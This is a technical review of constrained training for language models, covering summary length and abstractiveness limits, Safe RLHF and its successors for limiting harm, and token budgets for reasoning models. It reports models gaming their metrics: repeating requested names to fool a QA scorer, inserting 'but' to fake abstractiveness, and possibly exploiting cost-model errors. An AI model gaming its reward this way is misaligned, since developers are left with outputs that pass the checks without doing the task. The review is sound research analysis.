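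A high score is also only weak evidence of a good summary. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) compared automatic scores with human ratings of machine-written summaries. QA-F1, with questions from the reference summary, had a rank correlation of 0.14 with readability and 0.19 with relevance (1 is perfect agreement). ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap with the reference, had similar correlations of 0.13 and 0.18.

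Chan and colleagues write the QA constraint as a condition on each summary, but their training problem limits the expected cost, so a summary with a QA-F1 of 1 can offset another that scores 0.8. Summaries can't offset each other on length, because the length cost is never negative and its threshold is 0.

### How training exploited the costs

When Scialom and colleagues trained a summarizer with ROUGE-L as the reward, the score rose from 37.4 to 41.6, but human readability ratings fell from 7.07 to 2.14 out of 10. The summaries often began well and then drifted into meaningless text.

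Chan and colleagues had similar trouble with their costs. Under the QA constraint, the summarizer began repeating a requested name within a sentence, which made the QA model more likely to choose that name as its answer. The repetition cost didn't detect this because it counts three-word sequences, and most names have only one or two words. The researchers therefore added a cost equal to the share of sentences that repeat a requested name, with a threshold of 0. They had also trained the QA model on examples with repeated names, labeled unanswerable, but they still needed the extra constraint.

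Another limit applies to *abstractiveness*, the degree to which a summary uses its own wording. Chan and colleagues add up the squared lengths of the word sequences that the summary shares with the article, then divide by the number of words in the summary, so higher values mean more copying. Abstractiveness counts as low for values above 3.3, medium for values from 1.3 to 3.3, and high for values below 1.3. As with length, the user requests a bin and the cost is the distance from it, here divided by 3, with a threshold of 0.

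The model learned to insert the word "but" into copied passages, even where there was no contrast. This lowers the measured value because the measure squares the length of each copied passage. A 20-word summary copied as one passage has a value of 20²/20 = 20. Inserting "but" in the middle splits it into two 10-word passages in a 21-word summary, and the value falls to (10² + 10²)/21 ≈ 9.5, although "but" is the only new word.

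Chan and colleagues responded by adding a cost of 1 for any summary that contains "but" when the reference doesn't, again with a threshold of 0. This blocks only "but", and another conjunction would break up a copied passage just as well. They say that developers can extend the method to other words if a model starts to misuse them. But someone has to read the summaries to notice the problem, because the original cost falls when the model exploits it.

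### Compliance and quality

The length results are the clearest, because Chan and colleagues report the share of summaries in the requested length bin. When they requested the reference summary's bin on CNN/DailyMail, training with multipliers raised compliance from 74.09% to 94.37% for the pointer-generator and from 50.74% to 70.13% for DistilGPT2. About 6% and 30% of summaries therefore still violated the constraint, although a threshold of 0 allows no violations. They suggest that DistilGPT2's extensive pre-training made it harder to adapt. They also froze its bottom four layers while training with multipliers, which may have contributed.

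The summaries also matched the references more closely. ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap, rose from 35.1 to 39.8 for the pointer-generator and from 39.3 to 41.7 for DistilGPT2. Part of the gain may come from length alone, since Fan and colleagues note that this type of ROUGE score heavily penalizes summaries of the wrong length. The length experiment didn't include a model trained on BERTScore without a length cost, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of training on BERTScore.

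Compliance also depends on how hard the length bin is to meet. On DUC-2002, a set of news articles with longer reference summaries, every model met the shortest bin more than 90% of the time, because that bin allows any summary of up to 33 words. Multipliers made a large difference only in the longer bins tested.

The table compares three versions of DistilGPT2. All values are percentages except QA-F1, which ranges from 0 to 100. Newsroom-b is a set of news articles with more varied summaries than CNN/DailyMail.

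| Measure | Control tokens only | Tuned fixed penalties | Lagrange multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct length bin, CNN/DailyMail | 50.74 | 69.71 | 70.13 |
| QA-F1, CNN/DailyMail | 35.32 | 35.72 | 36.00 |
| Requested names present, CNN/DailyMail | 82.31 | 94.46 | 93.37 |
| Medium abstractiveness, CNN/DailyMail | 1.93 | 55.67 | 62.60 |
| High abstractiveness, CNN/DailyMail | 0.01 | 2.09 | 1.94 |
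| Medium abstractiveness, Newsroom-b | 0.47 | 72.37 | 72.48 |
| High abstractiveness, Newsroom-b | 0.37 | 80.95 | 87.09 |

Training had little effect on DistilGPT2's QA-F1, which rose by less than a point to 36.00. The threshold corresponds to 90 on this scale. Chan and colleagues don't report how many summaries met the threshold, but it can't have been more than 40%, because a larger share would have pushed the average above 36. The share of requested names in the summaries rose by 11 points, so the model learned to include names far more readily than the facts that answer the questions. The pointer-generator improved more, from 23.53 to 30.38, but ended lower.

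Human annotators rated DistilGPT2's summaries higher after it was trained with multipliers. They scored 100 summaries from each of three systems, on a scale from 1 to 5, for how well the summaries covered the requested names. DistilGPT2's score rose from 3.33 to 3.92. Its fluency rose from 4.65 to 4.83, and the share of its summaries without factual errors rose from 68% to 71%. The annotators didn't rate the version with fixed penalties, so these results don't show whether multipliers produce better summaries than tuned weights do.

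High abstractiveness on CNN/DailyMail was the worst failure, with only 1.94% of DistilGPT2's summaries in the requested bin. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where only 4.6% of the reference summaries are that abstractive, compared with 28.5% in Newsroom-b. A larger multiplier may not help much in such a case, because the algorithm learns from summaries that the model samples, and the model almost never samples a highly abstractive one.

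None of the costs measured factual accuracy, which fell when the models met the limit for high abstractiveness. On Newsroom-b, the pointer-generator met the high bin 98.88% of the time, but annotators found only 52% of those summaries factually consistent with the article, compared with 98% for the low bin, where the model could copy. DistilGPT2 fell from 96% in the low bin to 66% in the high bin. In one example, the article reported a £750 million sponsorship deal between Manchester United and Adidas, but the highly abstractive summary said the club was still hoping to secure it.

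### Multipliers that can only rise

Chan and colleagues' training curves show the multipliers for length and repetition rising throughout, even as the costs fall. These costs are never negative and their thresholds are 0, so no summary can lower a multiplier. After T steps with step size η, a multiplier equals

λ = 0.01 + η(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T)

where cₜ is the cost measured at step t. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it won't settle at a final value while violations continue. At the pointer-generator's final violation rate of about 6%, the average length cost would be at least 0.0056, because every summary in the wrong bin costs at least 0.1. Longer training would thus keep increasing the penalty.

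The result is a penalty weight that grows on a schedule. Its final size depends on the starting value, the step size and the number of steps, which the developer still has to choose. The schedule does respond to the data, because costs with more violations gain weight faster. A small tolerance would also let the weight fall. For example, if a developer used a yes-or-no cost for the wrong bin with a threshold of 0.05, the weight would fall whenever fewer than 5% of the sampled summaries were in the wrong bin.

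The QA multiplier can fall, because QA-F1 can exceed the required 0.9, but at an average QA-F1 of 0.36 it would rise by 0.54η per step. Lowering the required score to 0.7 would slow the rise to 0.34η. When a model is this far below the threshold, the threshold's exact value mostly determines how quickly the penalty grows.

The comparison with fixed penalties should therefore count settings as well as scores. Chan and colleagues had to tune two penalty weights for length and three each for entities and abstractiveness, and the weights they chose were all between 0.15 and 0.6. With multipliers, they had to choose a threshold only for QA-F1, since all the other thresholds were 0. They argue that a threshold is also easier to choose, because QA-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and a good summary should score close to 1, while there is no similar guide to whether a penalty weight should be 0.15 or 1.5. Their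 count leaves out the multipliers' starting value and step size, but a developer may be able to reuse those for every cost.

The scores were mostly close. Multipliers were ahead by about 6 or 7 points on two of the abstractiveness tests and slightly behind on two other measures in the table. Their main advantage in this study was that they needed less tuning. Neither method came close to enforcing the limits on every output. Chan and colleagues' method relies entirely on training, so at test time the system returns its first summary without checking it. A program could instead count the words and trigger a revision.

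### Length control since 2021

Many later summarizers went back to weighted rewards. *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) moved the length request into an ordinary instruction and found that a reward computed by a simple length rule generally controlled length better than one from a trained model.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, combine a reward for covering the right topics with a length reward of exp(−|target − length|/target). A summary of exactly the target length earns 1, and one twice as long earns 0.37. They divide each reward by its standard deviation to put them on a similar scale, then double the weight on topics, a factor they chose using development data. Early versions without good length control wrote summaries up to five times too long. The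 length reward discourages this but sets no limit, because a better topic score can make up for extra words.

The form of the length reward also affects compliance. Fujikoshi and Okadome (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Reward Functions*, used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) to train Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B model on instructions such as "within 100 words". GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before training, the model followed 34.1% of the length instructions on CNN/DailyMail. A reward of 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise raised this to 49.9%, while a penalty for each word outside the allowed range raised it to 70.5%. The yes-or-no reward matches the evaluation, but it doesn't reward the model for getting closer. With the per-word penalty, the average deviation from the allowed range fell from 21.2 words to 1.7.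 Quality, as judged by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, fell from 17.8 to 17.1 out of 20.

A large fixed weight on a length penalty can push summaries well below the threshold, as happened in LinkedIn's deployed job search system. Behdin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Large Language Models Serving Systems for Semantic Job Search*, trained a model to shorten job descriptions for another model that ranks search results. For long descriptions, one version of the penalty was zero if the summary was at most a third of the original length, a reduction of about 67%, and grew with the square of any excess above that. With the same threshold throughout, the summaries were 69% shorter than the originals at a penalty weight of 0.05, 92% shorter at a weight of 1, and 94% shorter at a weight of 10. Behdin and colleagues explain that a large weight penalizes any overshoot so heavily that the model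 learns to stay well below the threshold. The extra shortening increased the loss in ranking quality from 1.1% to 2.4%.

A multiplier might not have solved this problem. The penalty is never negative, so with a threshold of 0 its multiplier could only rise, and longer training would push the summaries further below the limit. LinkedIn eventually chose a penalty with no threshold. It had decided to accept a 2% loss in ranking quality, and it picked the weight that gave a 93% reduction at that loss.

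The most precise length control now comes from changing how the model generates text. Headlines and notifications often have to fit a set number of characters, but Chan and colleagues' bins count words, which the survey *Controllable Text Summarization* (2023) lists as a limitation. *Training-Free Character-Length Control in Summarization with Diffusion Language Models* (Castle, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) uses models that start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over many steps. At each step, the program adds the characters in the finished tokens to the expected number of characters in the blanks. It removes blanks if the total is too high and inserts more if it is too low.

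Across three datasets and two models, at least 98.3% of the new method's summaries came within ten characters of the target length. For GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the figure was 11.1% on CNN/DailyMail when the prompt stated the number of characters. Human raters scored the two systems almost equally on that dataset, at 4.27 and 4.31 out of 5. The new method was slow on long articles, taking about 9 seconds per summary on CNN/DailyMail and more than 20 seconds on scientific papers.

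Castle and colleagues aim for a target length, so a summary that is nine characters over it counts as a success. A developer with a hard maximum could set the target ten characters below it. If the accuracy stayed the same, at least 98% of the summaries would fit, and a program would still have to catch the rest.

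## Limits on average harm in preference training

Because harm, unlike word count, has no formula, developers train a cost function on human judgments and limit its average during *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning tunes the language model to raise the predicted reward.

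*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a second model that predicts harm and a limit on the average harm it predicts. Later methods mostly keep this constraint and change how training enforces it. The experiments use small models from 2023 and 2024, so their violation rates are more useful for comparing methods than for judging current chatbots.

### A cost model with a fixed zero

Annotators who give only one overall preference have to decide for themselves how to weigh a detailed but dangerous answer against a refusal. Dai and colleagues asked annotators to compare answers on helpfulness and harm separately. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", an annotator can record that a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single preference.

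They also labeled each answer as safe or unsafe. A safe answer had to pose no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. The helpfulness comparisons train the reward model, and the harm comparisons and labels train the cost model. For a pair in which annotators judged y₁ more harmful than y₂, the cost model's loss is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

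Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is small when the more harmful answer has the higher cost. The other two are small when unsafe answers have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs.

A threshold of 0 is meaningful only because answers are labeled safe or unsafe. Suppose an unsafe answer has a cost of 2 and a safe one has a cost of −1, which gives a loss of about 0.49. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the comparison term unchanged, but the total loss rises to 4.07 because the safe answer now has a cost of 4. With comparisons alone, both sets of costs would fit the data equally well, even though only the first puts the safe answer below the threshold.

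In the first of three training rounds, the cost model's rankings of test pairs matched the annotators' 74% of the time, and it predicted the safe/unsafe label correctly 96% of the time. Label accuracy fell to about 85% in the later rounds, which used harder prompts from *red-teaming* (researchers' attempts to provoke harmful answers).

### Safe RLHF's constraint and results

Dai and colleagues first formulate the problem as requiring C ≤ 0 for every possible answer. They then limit the average of C, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every answer is safe. The threshold was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

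The threshold on average cost has been described as a way to control the probability of harmful answers, but it does so only loosely. Suppose costs never fall below −15. An average of −3 still allows almost 80% of answers to be harmful, with costs slightly above 0, if the rest have costs of −15. Lowering the threshold makes harmful answers less likely in practice, but it doesn't set a useful limit on how many there are.

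The multiplier update differs slightly from the usual one:

λ ← λ · exp(αλ(C̄ − d))

Here C̄ is a moving average of the cost, d is the threshold and α is the step size. With the first round's settings, λ = 1 and α = 0.01, an average cost of 6 raises λ to about 1.06. The exponential keeps λ positive but makes a small λ change slowly. At λ = 0.1, the same average cost raises λ by only 0.0006, a hundredth as much. If a long run of safe answers drives λ down, the penalty will rise slowly when harmful answers reappear.

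The training loss also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ and splits the KL penalty equally between the reward and the cost. Multiplying the result back by 1 + λ shows what the algorithm optimizes:

r − λC − ½β(1 + λ)·KL

A larger multiplier therefore strengthens both the penalty for harm and the KL term, which pulls the model toward the original. In the standard constrained problem, by contrast, the weight on the KL term stays at β.

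The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B trained on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. Over the three rounds, the share of answers that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In pairwise comparisons, human evaluators also rated the final model more helpful than Alpaca-7B. Each round after the first used new red-team prompts and retrained the reward and cost models, so the improvement can't be attributed to the multiplier alone. The 2.45% figure also comes from human labels and doesn't measure the share of answers above the cost threshold.

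Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's evaluations, weights of 5 or more and of 0.5 or less improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two goals better but still did worse than Safe RLHF. The weights were widely spaced, so a better one may lie between those they tried.

### Computing the multiplier before training

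If a good fixed weight exists, a developer could save computation by finding it first. The method in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* does this by using the KL term's formula for the best policy at each λ. For one cost constraint, the dual function is

D(λ) = β · Eₓ[log E_y exp((r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − d))/β)]

where the inner average is over answers y from the *original* model. The slope of D at λ is d minus the average cost that the best policy for that λ would have. If the constraint binds, D is therefore lowest where this predicted average equals the threshold.

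The developer first samples answers from the original model and scores them with the reward and cost models. Minimizing D over these scores gives λ, and the developer can reuse the scores for a different threshold or β. The developer then trains the language model once, with the reward r − λc.

In the experiments, this last step used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a 2023 method that replaces reinforcement learning with a classification loss. DPO relies on the fact that the best KL-regularized policy π for a reward r satisfies

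r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ then depends only on how much training has raised the probability of each answer. DPO adjusts the language model directly until these preference probabilities match the recorded preferences. For one-shot alignment, a program creates the preferences, choosing the answer with the higher r − λc more often.

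The researchers tested this version, MoCAN, on Alpaca-7B with Dai and colleagues' first-round reward and cost models. They drew 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts to find λ. They then trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of about 27,000 pairs with separate helpfulness and safety preferences. They used a margin constraint, which requires the average cost to be a set amount below the original model's.

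| λ | Predicted fall in average cost | Measured fall, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight intervals include the prediction, and in the other two cases the model was safer than predicted. At λ = 2, the prediction is at the top of the interval, so the trained model probably fell slightly short of it. Even the largest margin may not bring the average cost down to a threshold of 0. Peng and colleagues measured an average cost of 6.24 for Alpaca-7B with the same cost model, and a fall of 5.39 would leave it at about 0.85.

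The prediction also needs at least about 100 answers per prompt. With fewer, the estimated λ was too high for large margins, probably because small samples contain too few very safe answers. Using more than about 600 prompts made little difference. Each training run took about 15 hours on one GPU.

In comparisons judged by GPT-4, MoCAN balanced helpfulness and safety better than the other methods tested, including Safe RLHF. MoCAN finds a suitable weight and then keeps it fixed, so this result complicates Dai and colleagues' case for adjusting the multiplier throughout training.

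### Training without a separate cost model

MoCAN avoids reinforcement learning but still needs reward and cost models. An earlier method, from *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), also uses DPO with the combined reward r − λc, but it alternates between training the policy and updating λ. Each new λ requires another round of training, which the one-shot method avoids.

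Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, remove the cost model. They first use ordinary DPO to train a policy πᵣ for helpfulness alone. For a given λ, let π be the best policy for r − λc. Subtracting the DPO formula for π from the one for πᵣ gives

λc(x, y) = β log(πᵣ(y | x)/π(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

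An answer has a high cost if it is much less likely under the constrained policy than under the helpfulness policy. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so people's judgments about which is more harmful can train π directly.

The constant doesn't cancel in an average cost, however, so a developer who wants an absolute threshold needs information about where zero lies, such as Dai and colleagues' safety labels. A margin over the original model doesn't require this, because the constant appears in both averages and drops out of the difference. The one-shot researchers use such a margin in PeCAN, a version of their method that replaces the reward and cost models with two DPO-trained policies, one for helpfulness and one for safety. PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, which they attribute to inaccurate probabilities in those two policies.

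Wei and colleagues also propose a version that does not assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores. This version limits the average probability that people would judge an output more harmful than a comparison answer, rather than the average cost. The limit is easier to interpret but relative, since an output can meet it because the comparison answers are worse. The experiments used Alpaca-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with data from PKU-SafeRLHF and two other collections.

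The theoretical guarantees for these methods cover different sources of error. The one-shot analysis bounds the average violation in terms of the cost model's error, but it assumes that the best policy for the true cost also meets the constraint under the estimated cost. Wei and colleagues object that developers can't easily verify this assumption. Their bounds limit how much errors in the learned preferences can affect the final policy's reward and average cost. When the training data is fixed in advance, these bounds depend on how well it covers the relevant answers, so the researchers also analyze versions that collect new comparisons during training.

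### The gap left by network parameters

The one-shot method calculates λ for the best policy among all possible ones, but a network with a fixed set of parameters may not be able to represent that policy. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that one-shot methods therefore don't find the best policy the network can represent. They go back to updating the policy and λ repeatedly.

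The duality gap again shrinks in proportion to ν, the network's error in matching the hardest policy to represent. The bound on the learned policy's constraint violation shrinks in proportion to √ν, so making ν 100 times smaller makes that bound only 10 times smaller.

MoCAN's predicted and measured costs differ partly because a one-shot method doesn't correct λ when the trained model misses the target. Repeated updates adjust λ in response to the model's actual cost, but they require more training, and the constraint still applies only to the average cost.

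### Penalizing each harmful answer

Better estimates of λ can't prevent very safe answers from offsetting harmful ones. Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), Peng and colleagues' method based on clipped costs, sets a limit of 0 for every prompt–answer pair instead of limiting the average. In the earlier example with costs of −10 and 5, Safe RLHF's multiplier would fall, but RePO's penalty weight would rise because it responds to the clipped mean of 2.5.

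In each training step, RePO divides the answers into safe and unsafe ones. For safe answers, the update uses only the reward. For unsafe ones, it combines reward and cost as (reward − λ·cost)/(1 + λ). The split has to use the raw cost because the reinforcement learning algorithm works with *advantages*, which measure whether an answer did better or worse than expected. An answer can be much less harmful than expected and still be unsafe.

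Enforcing the per-output limit exactly would require λ to grow without bound, but Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training stable. Once λ reaches the cap, RePO penalizes the average excess over the limit with a fixed weight.

Peng and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which applies DPO to one goal and then the other. The table gives violation rates against a threshold of 0 and changes in reward relative to the starting model.

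| Starting model and training | Average cost | Violation rate | Change in reward | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, no further training | 6.24 | 56.0% | – | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | −0.71 | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 19.3% | −0.19 | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | +1.01 | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, instruction training only | 7.51 | 58.4% | – | 22.0% |
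| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | −1.20 | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, SACPO | 4.12 | 46.3% | +2.90 | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | +0.16 | 68.6% |

The Llama results are the fairer comparison, because Peng and colleagues trained all three versions themselves. For Alpaca-7B, they used models that the developers of Safe RLHF and SACPO had released. On Llama, RePO cut the violation rate by almost two-thirds compared with Safe RLHF and achieved higher reward. SACPO achieved the highest reward but did not meet even the average constraint.

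RePO was trained against the same cost model that measured its violations, so part of its advantage could come from exploiting errors in that model. GPT-4 also rated RePO's answers the safest, which suggests that much of the improvement is real. But on Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 rated SACPO's answers safe more often than Safe RLHF's, although SACPO's violation rate under the cost model was twice as high.

Chittepu and colleagues describe two alternatives to limiting average cost. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that a model is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

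### What Certifiable Safe RLHF certifies

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* keeps the average constraint but replaces the cost model and the multiplier. It objects that comparisons can overwhelm the safety labels in the original cost model. Comparing two safe answers requires ranking one as more harmful, which pushes its cost up. Five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels, and the paper argues that this imbalance can give a safe answer a positive cost.

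That count doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, in which every pair contributes two label terms and one comparison, so five answers produce 20 label terms. Suppose the safe answer with the highest cost has a positive cost. Each comparison with another safe answer pushes that cost up with a gradient of at most ½, while the label term in the same pair pushes it down with a gradient of more than ½. A cost model that fitted this loss exactly would therefore give no safe answer a positive cost, as long as annotators never ranked a safe answer as more harmful than an unsafe one.

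The paper's evidence of actual errors is more convincing. One test answer told a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored it as unsafe, apparently because of its wording. The replacement, a version of Llama 2 7B trained only on safe/unsafe labels, gave the answer 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and agreed with human safety judgments about 92% of the time.

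The paper's other objection is that multiplier methods guarantee safety only on average over training, while a developer releases one model. This is a problem for the basic algorithm, but the paper overstates it by saying that no Lagrangian method can offer a comparable guarantee. Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges under idealized conditions. The paper also says that developers need to tune the multiplier for individual prompts, but a single average constraint has only one multiplier.

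The method replaces the multiplier with a rectified penalty, λ·max(0, E[c] − d), whose weight λ is fixed. The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem that assumes rewards lie between −R and R. Under that assumption, if λ is at least R/ε, the best policy for this objective has an average cost of at most d + ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that meets the constraint. This is because the constrained policy incurs no penalty, so the penalized policy can exceed the threshold d only if its extra reward is at least as large as its penalty.

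The theorem's stated weight, λ = R/ε, is too small by a factor of two because rewards between −R and R can differ by as much as 2R. Suppose R = 1 and ε = 0.1, so λ = 10. Output A has a reward of −1 and a cost exactly at the threshold, while output B has a reward of 1 and a cost 0.15 above the threshold. B scores 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5 and A scores −1, so the best policy always picks B and exceeds the threshold by more than ε. The theorem holds with a weight of 2R/ε, or with R/ε if rewards are never negative.

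The bound is also hard to apply to a trained model. It assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and it leaves out the KL term used in practice. The researchers use a moderate fixed weight λ, chosen without knowing R. If rewards ranged from −10 to 10, the bound for a weight of 10 would allow the average cost to exceed the threshold by up to 2, which guarantees nothing for a score that can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.05 would require a weight of 400.

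The theorem also doesn't cover single outputs, a limitation noted in the paper. But the new cost model's scores can't be negative, which limits how much very safe answers can offset harmful ones. A limit on the average score therefore also limits the share of high-scoring outputs. If the average is at most 0.05, no more than 10% of outputs can score above 0.5. This bound applies to prompts like those in training, so it doesn't certify safety against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

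The paper reports better results on jailbreak prompts than earlier methods. Human evaluators preferred its model's answers about 60% of the time for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But a win rate compares two models and doesn't measure how often either exceeded its threshold.

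## Token budgets in training reasoning models

A program can count tokens exactly, so a limit on tokens avoids the errors of a learned harm score. Such limits matter most for *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. These steps can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and longer outputs are slower and cost more to produce.

### Why reasoning grows longer

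Developers usually train reasoning models on problems with known answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model uses 50 tokens or 2,000, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out. Checking the result again doesn't lower the reward and sometimes catches a mistake. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) blames this kind of reward for chains of thought full of repeated verification.

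The training algorithm can add to the problem by encouraging longer wrong answers. GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, divides each answer's update by its number of tokens. If a wrong answer has a training signal of −1, each token therefore receives a penalty of 1/1,000 in a 1,000-token answer but only 1/4,000 in a 4,000-token answer. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant without this division for this reason.

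Reinforcement learning can lengthen or shorten answers. In *RM-R1* (2025), responses grew steadily when training started from a model without prior training on reasoning examples. But *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that training with a cap of 4,096 tokens per answer shortened the answers even without a length penalty. This is probably because an answer cut off before its conclusion receives no reward.

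### Fixed length rewards

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the budget in the prompt. They add an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each problem, with targets drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. Their first model, L1-Exact, is trained to hit a target length n with the reward

1{correct} − 0.0003·|n − L|

where L is the length of the answer and 1{correct} is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7. If it misses by more than 3,333, it earns less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length.

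L1-Max treats the token budget n as a maximum. A correct answer earns a reward of 0.5 + 0.0003(n − L), clipped to between 0 and 1, where L is the output length in tokens. A wrong answer earns 0. With a maximum of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer earns 0.5 at 2,000 tokens, 0.2 at 3,000 and 0 at about 3,667 or more. It earns 0.8 at 1,000 tokens, so the reward also favors shortening outputs that are already within the budget.

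On math problems, the average length of L1-Exact's answers was within about 3% of the target, but answers that were too long and too short cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this, was 18%, and 500 more training steps reduced it to 10%. Control was weaker outside mathematics, with average errors of 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge before the extra training.

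Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compare the length of each correct answer with that of other correct answers to the same problem. An answer's reward is 1 − α·σ(z), where z is its length in standard deviations above their average and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With α = 0.2, an answer of average length gets 0.9 and one two standard deviations longer gets 0.82. Hard problems can therefore have long solutions without a large penalty, and any correct answer still gets more than a wrong one. On the MATH benchmark, training with α = 0.1 shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, with a 1% loss of accuracy.

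The weight α doesn't correspond to any particular number of tokens, as Arora and Zanette acknowledge, so a developer with a set budget would again have to find the weight by trial and error.

### One training step in LACONIC

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the budget B directly and learns the penalty weight. It maximizes the expected reward subject to E[L] ≤ B. The constraint applies to the average because competition problems need more tokens than simple arithmetic.

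In each step, the model samples a group of answers to every problem in a batch. An answer within the budget has no cost, and a longer one has a cost equal to its excess as a fraction of B:

c = max(0, (L − B)/B)

The program subtracts λc from the answer's reward. It then subtracts the group's mean from each penalized reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose B is 2,000, λ is 0.2 and the model samples four answers.

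| Answer | Tokens | Cost | Penalized reward | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,500 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.08 |
| Correct | 3,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Wrong | 4,000 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.18 |

The second answer's penalized reward is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. This answer is over budget, but its normalized value is positive because half of the answers in the group are wrong, so training still makes it more probable.

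Finally, the program updates the multiplier:

λ ← λ + η(L̄/B − 1), kept between 0 and a cap Λ

Here L̄ is the batch's average length. If these four answers were the whole batch, L̄ would be 2,375, and a step size of 0.002 would raise λ from 0.2 to about 0.2004. This update uses the unclipped average, so short answers do offset long ones here. λ can therefore fall, unlike most of the multipliers in Chan and colleagues' summarizer. Once λ reaches zero, training is ordinary GRPO until the average exceeds the budget again.

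### Why a linear cost collapses

The standard Lagrangian for an average constraint would also use the unclipped cost (L − B)/B in the policy update. Shortening an answer would then raise its penalized reward, even if it were already far below the budget. If all the answers to a hard problem were wrong, the shortest one would have the highest penalized reward, and training would reinforce it.

Normalization makes this worse because, as Arora and Zanette show, dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the penalty weight when every answer in a group is correct. In their example, rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, and the shortest answer's normalized reward is √3 for any α. Accuracy dropped sharply when they trained with this normalization, so they left it out. The same cancellation occurs with a linear cost whenever a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, so even a tiny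 λ produces strong pressure to shorten them.

Liu and colleagues observed the collapse in two models. With a linear cost and a budget of 550 tokens, the training accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 40% to 8%, and its average answer shrank to fewer than 10 tokens. The model later recovered and nearly matched LACONIC on the tests. DeepScaleR-1.5B also collapsed early in training with a budget of 1,500 tokens, but its final answers averaged 3,281 tokens, compared with 2,119 for LACONIC.

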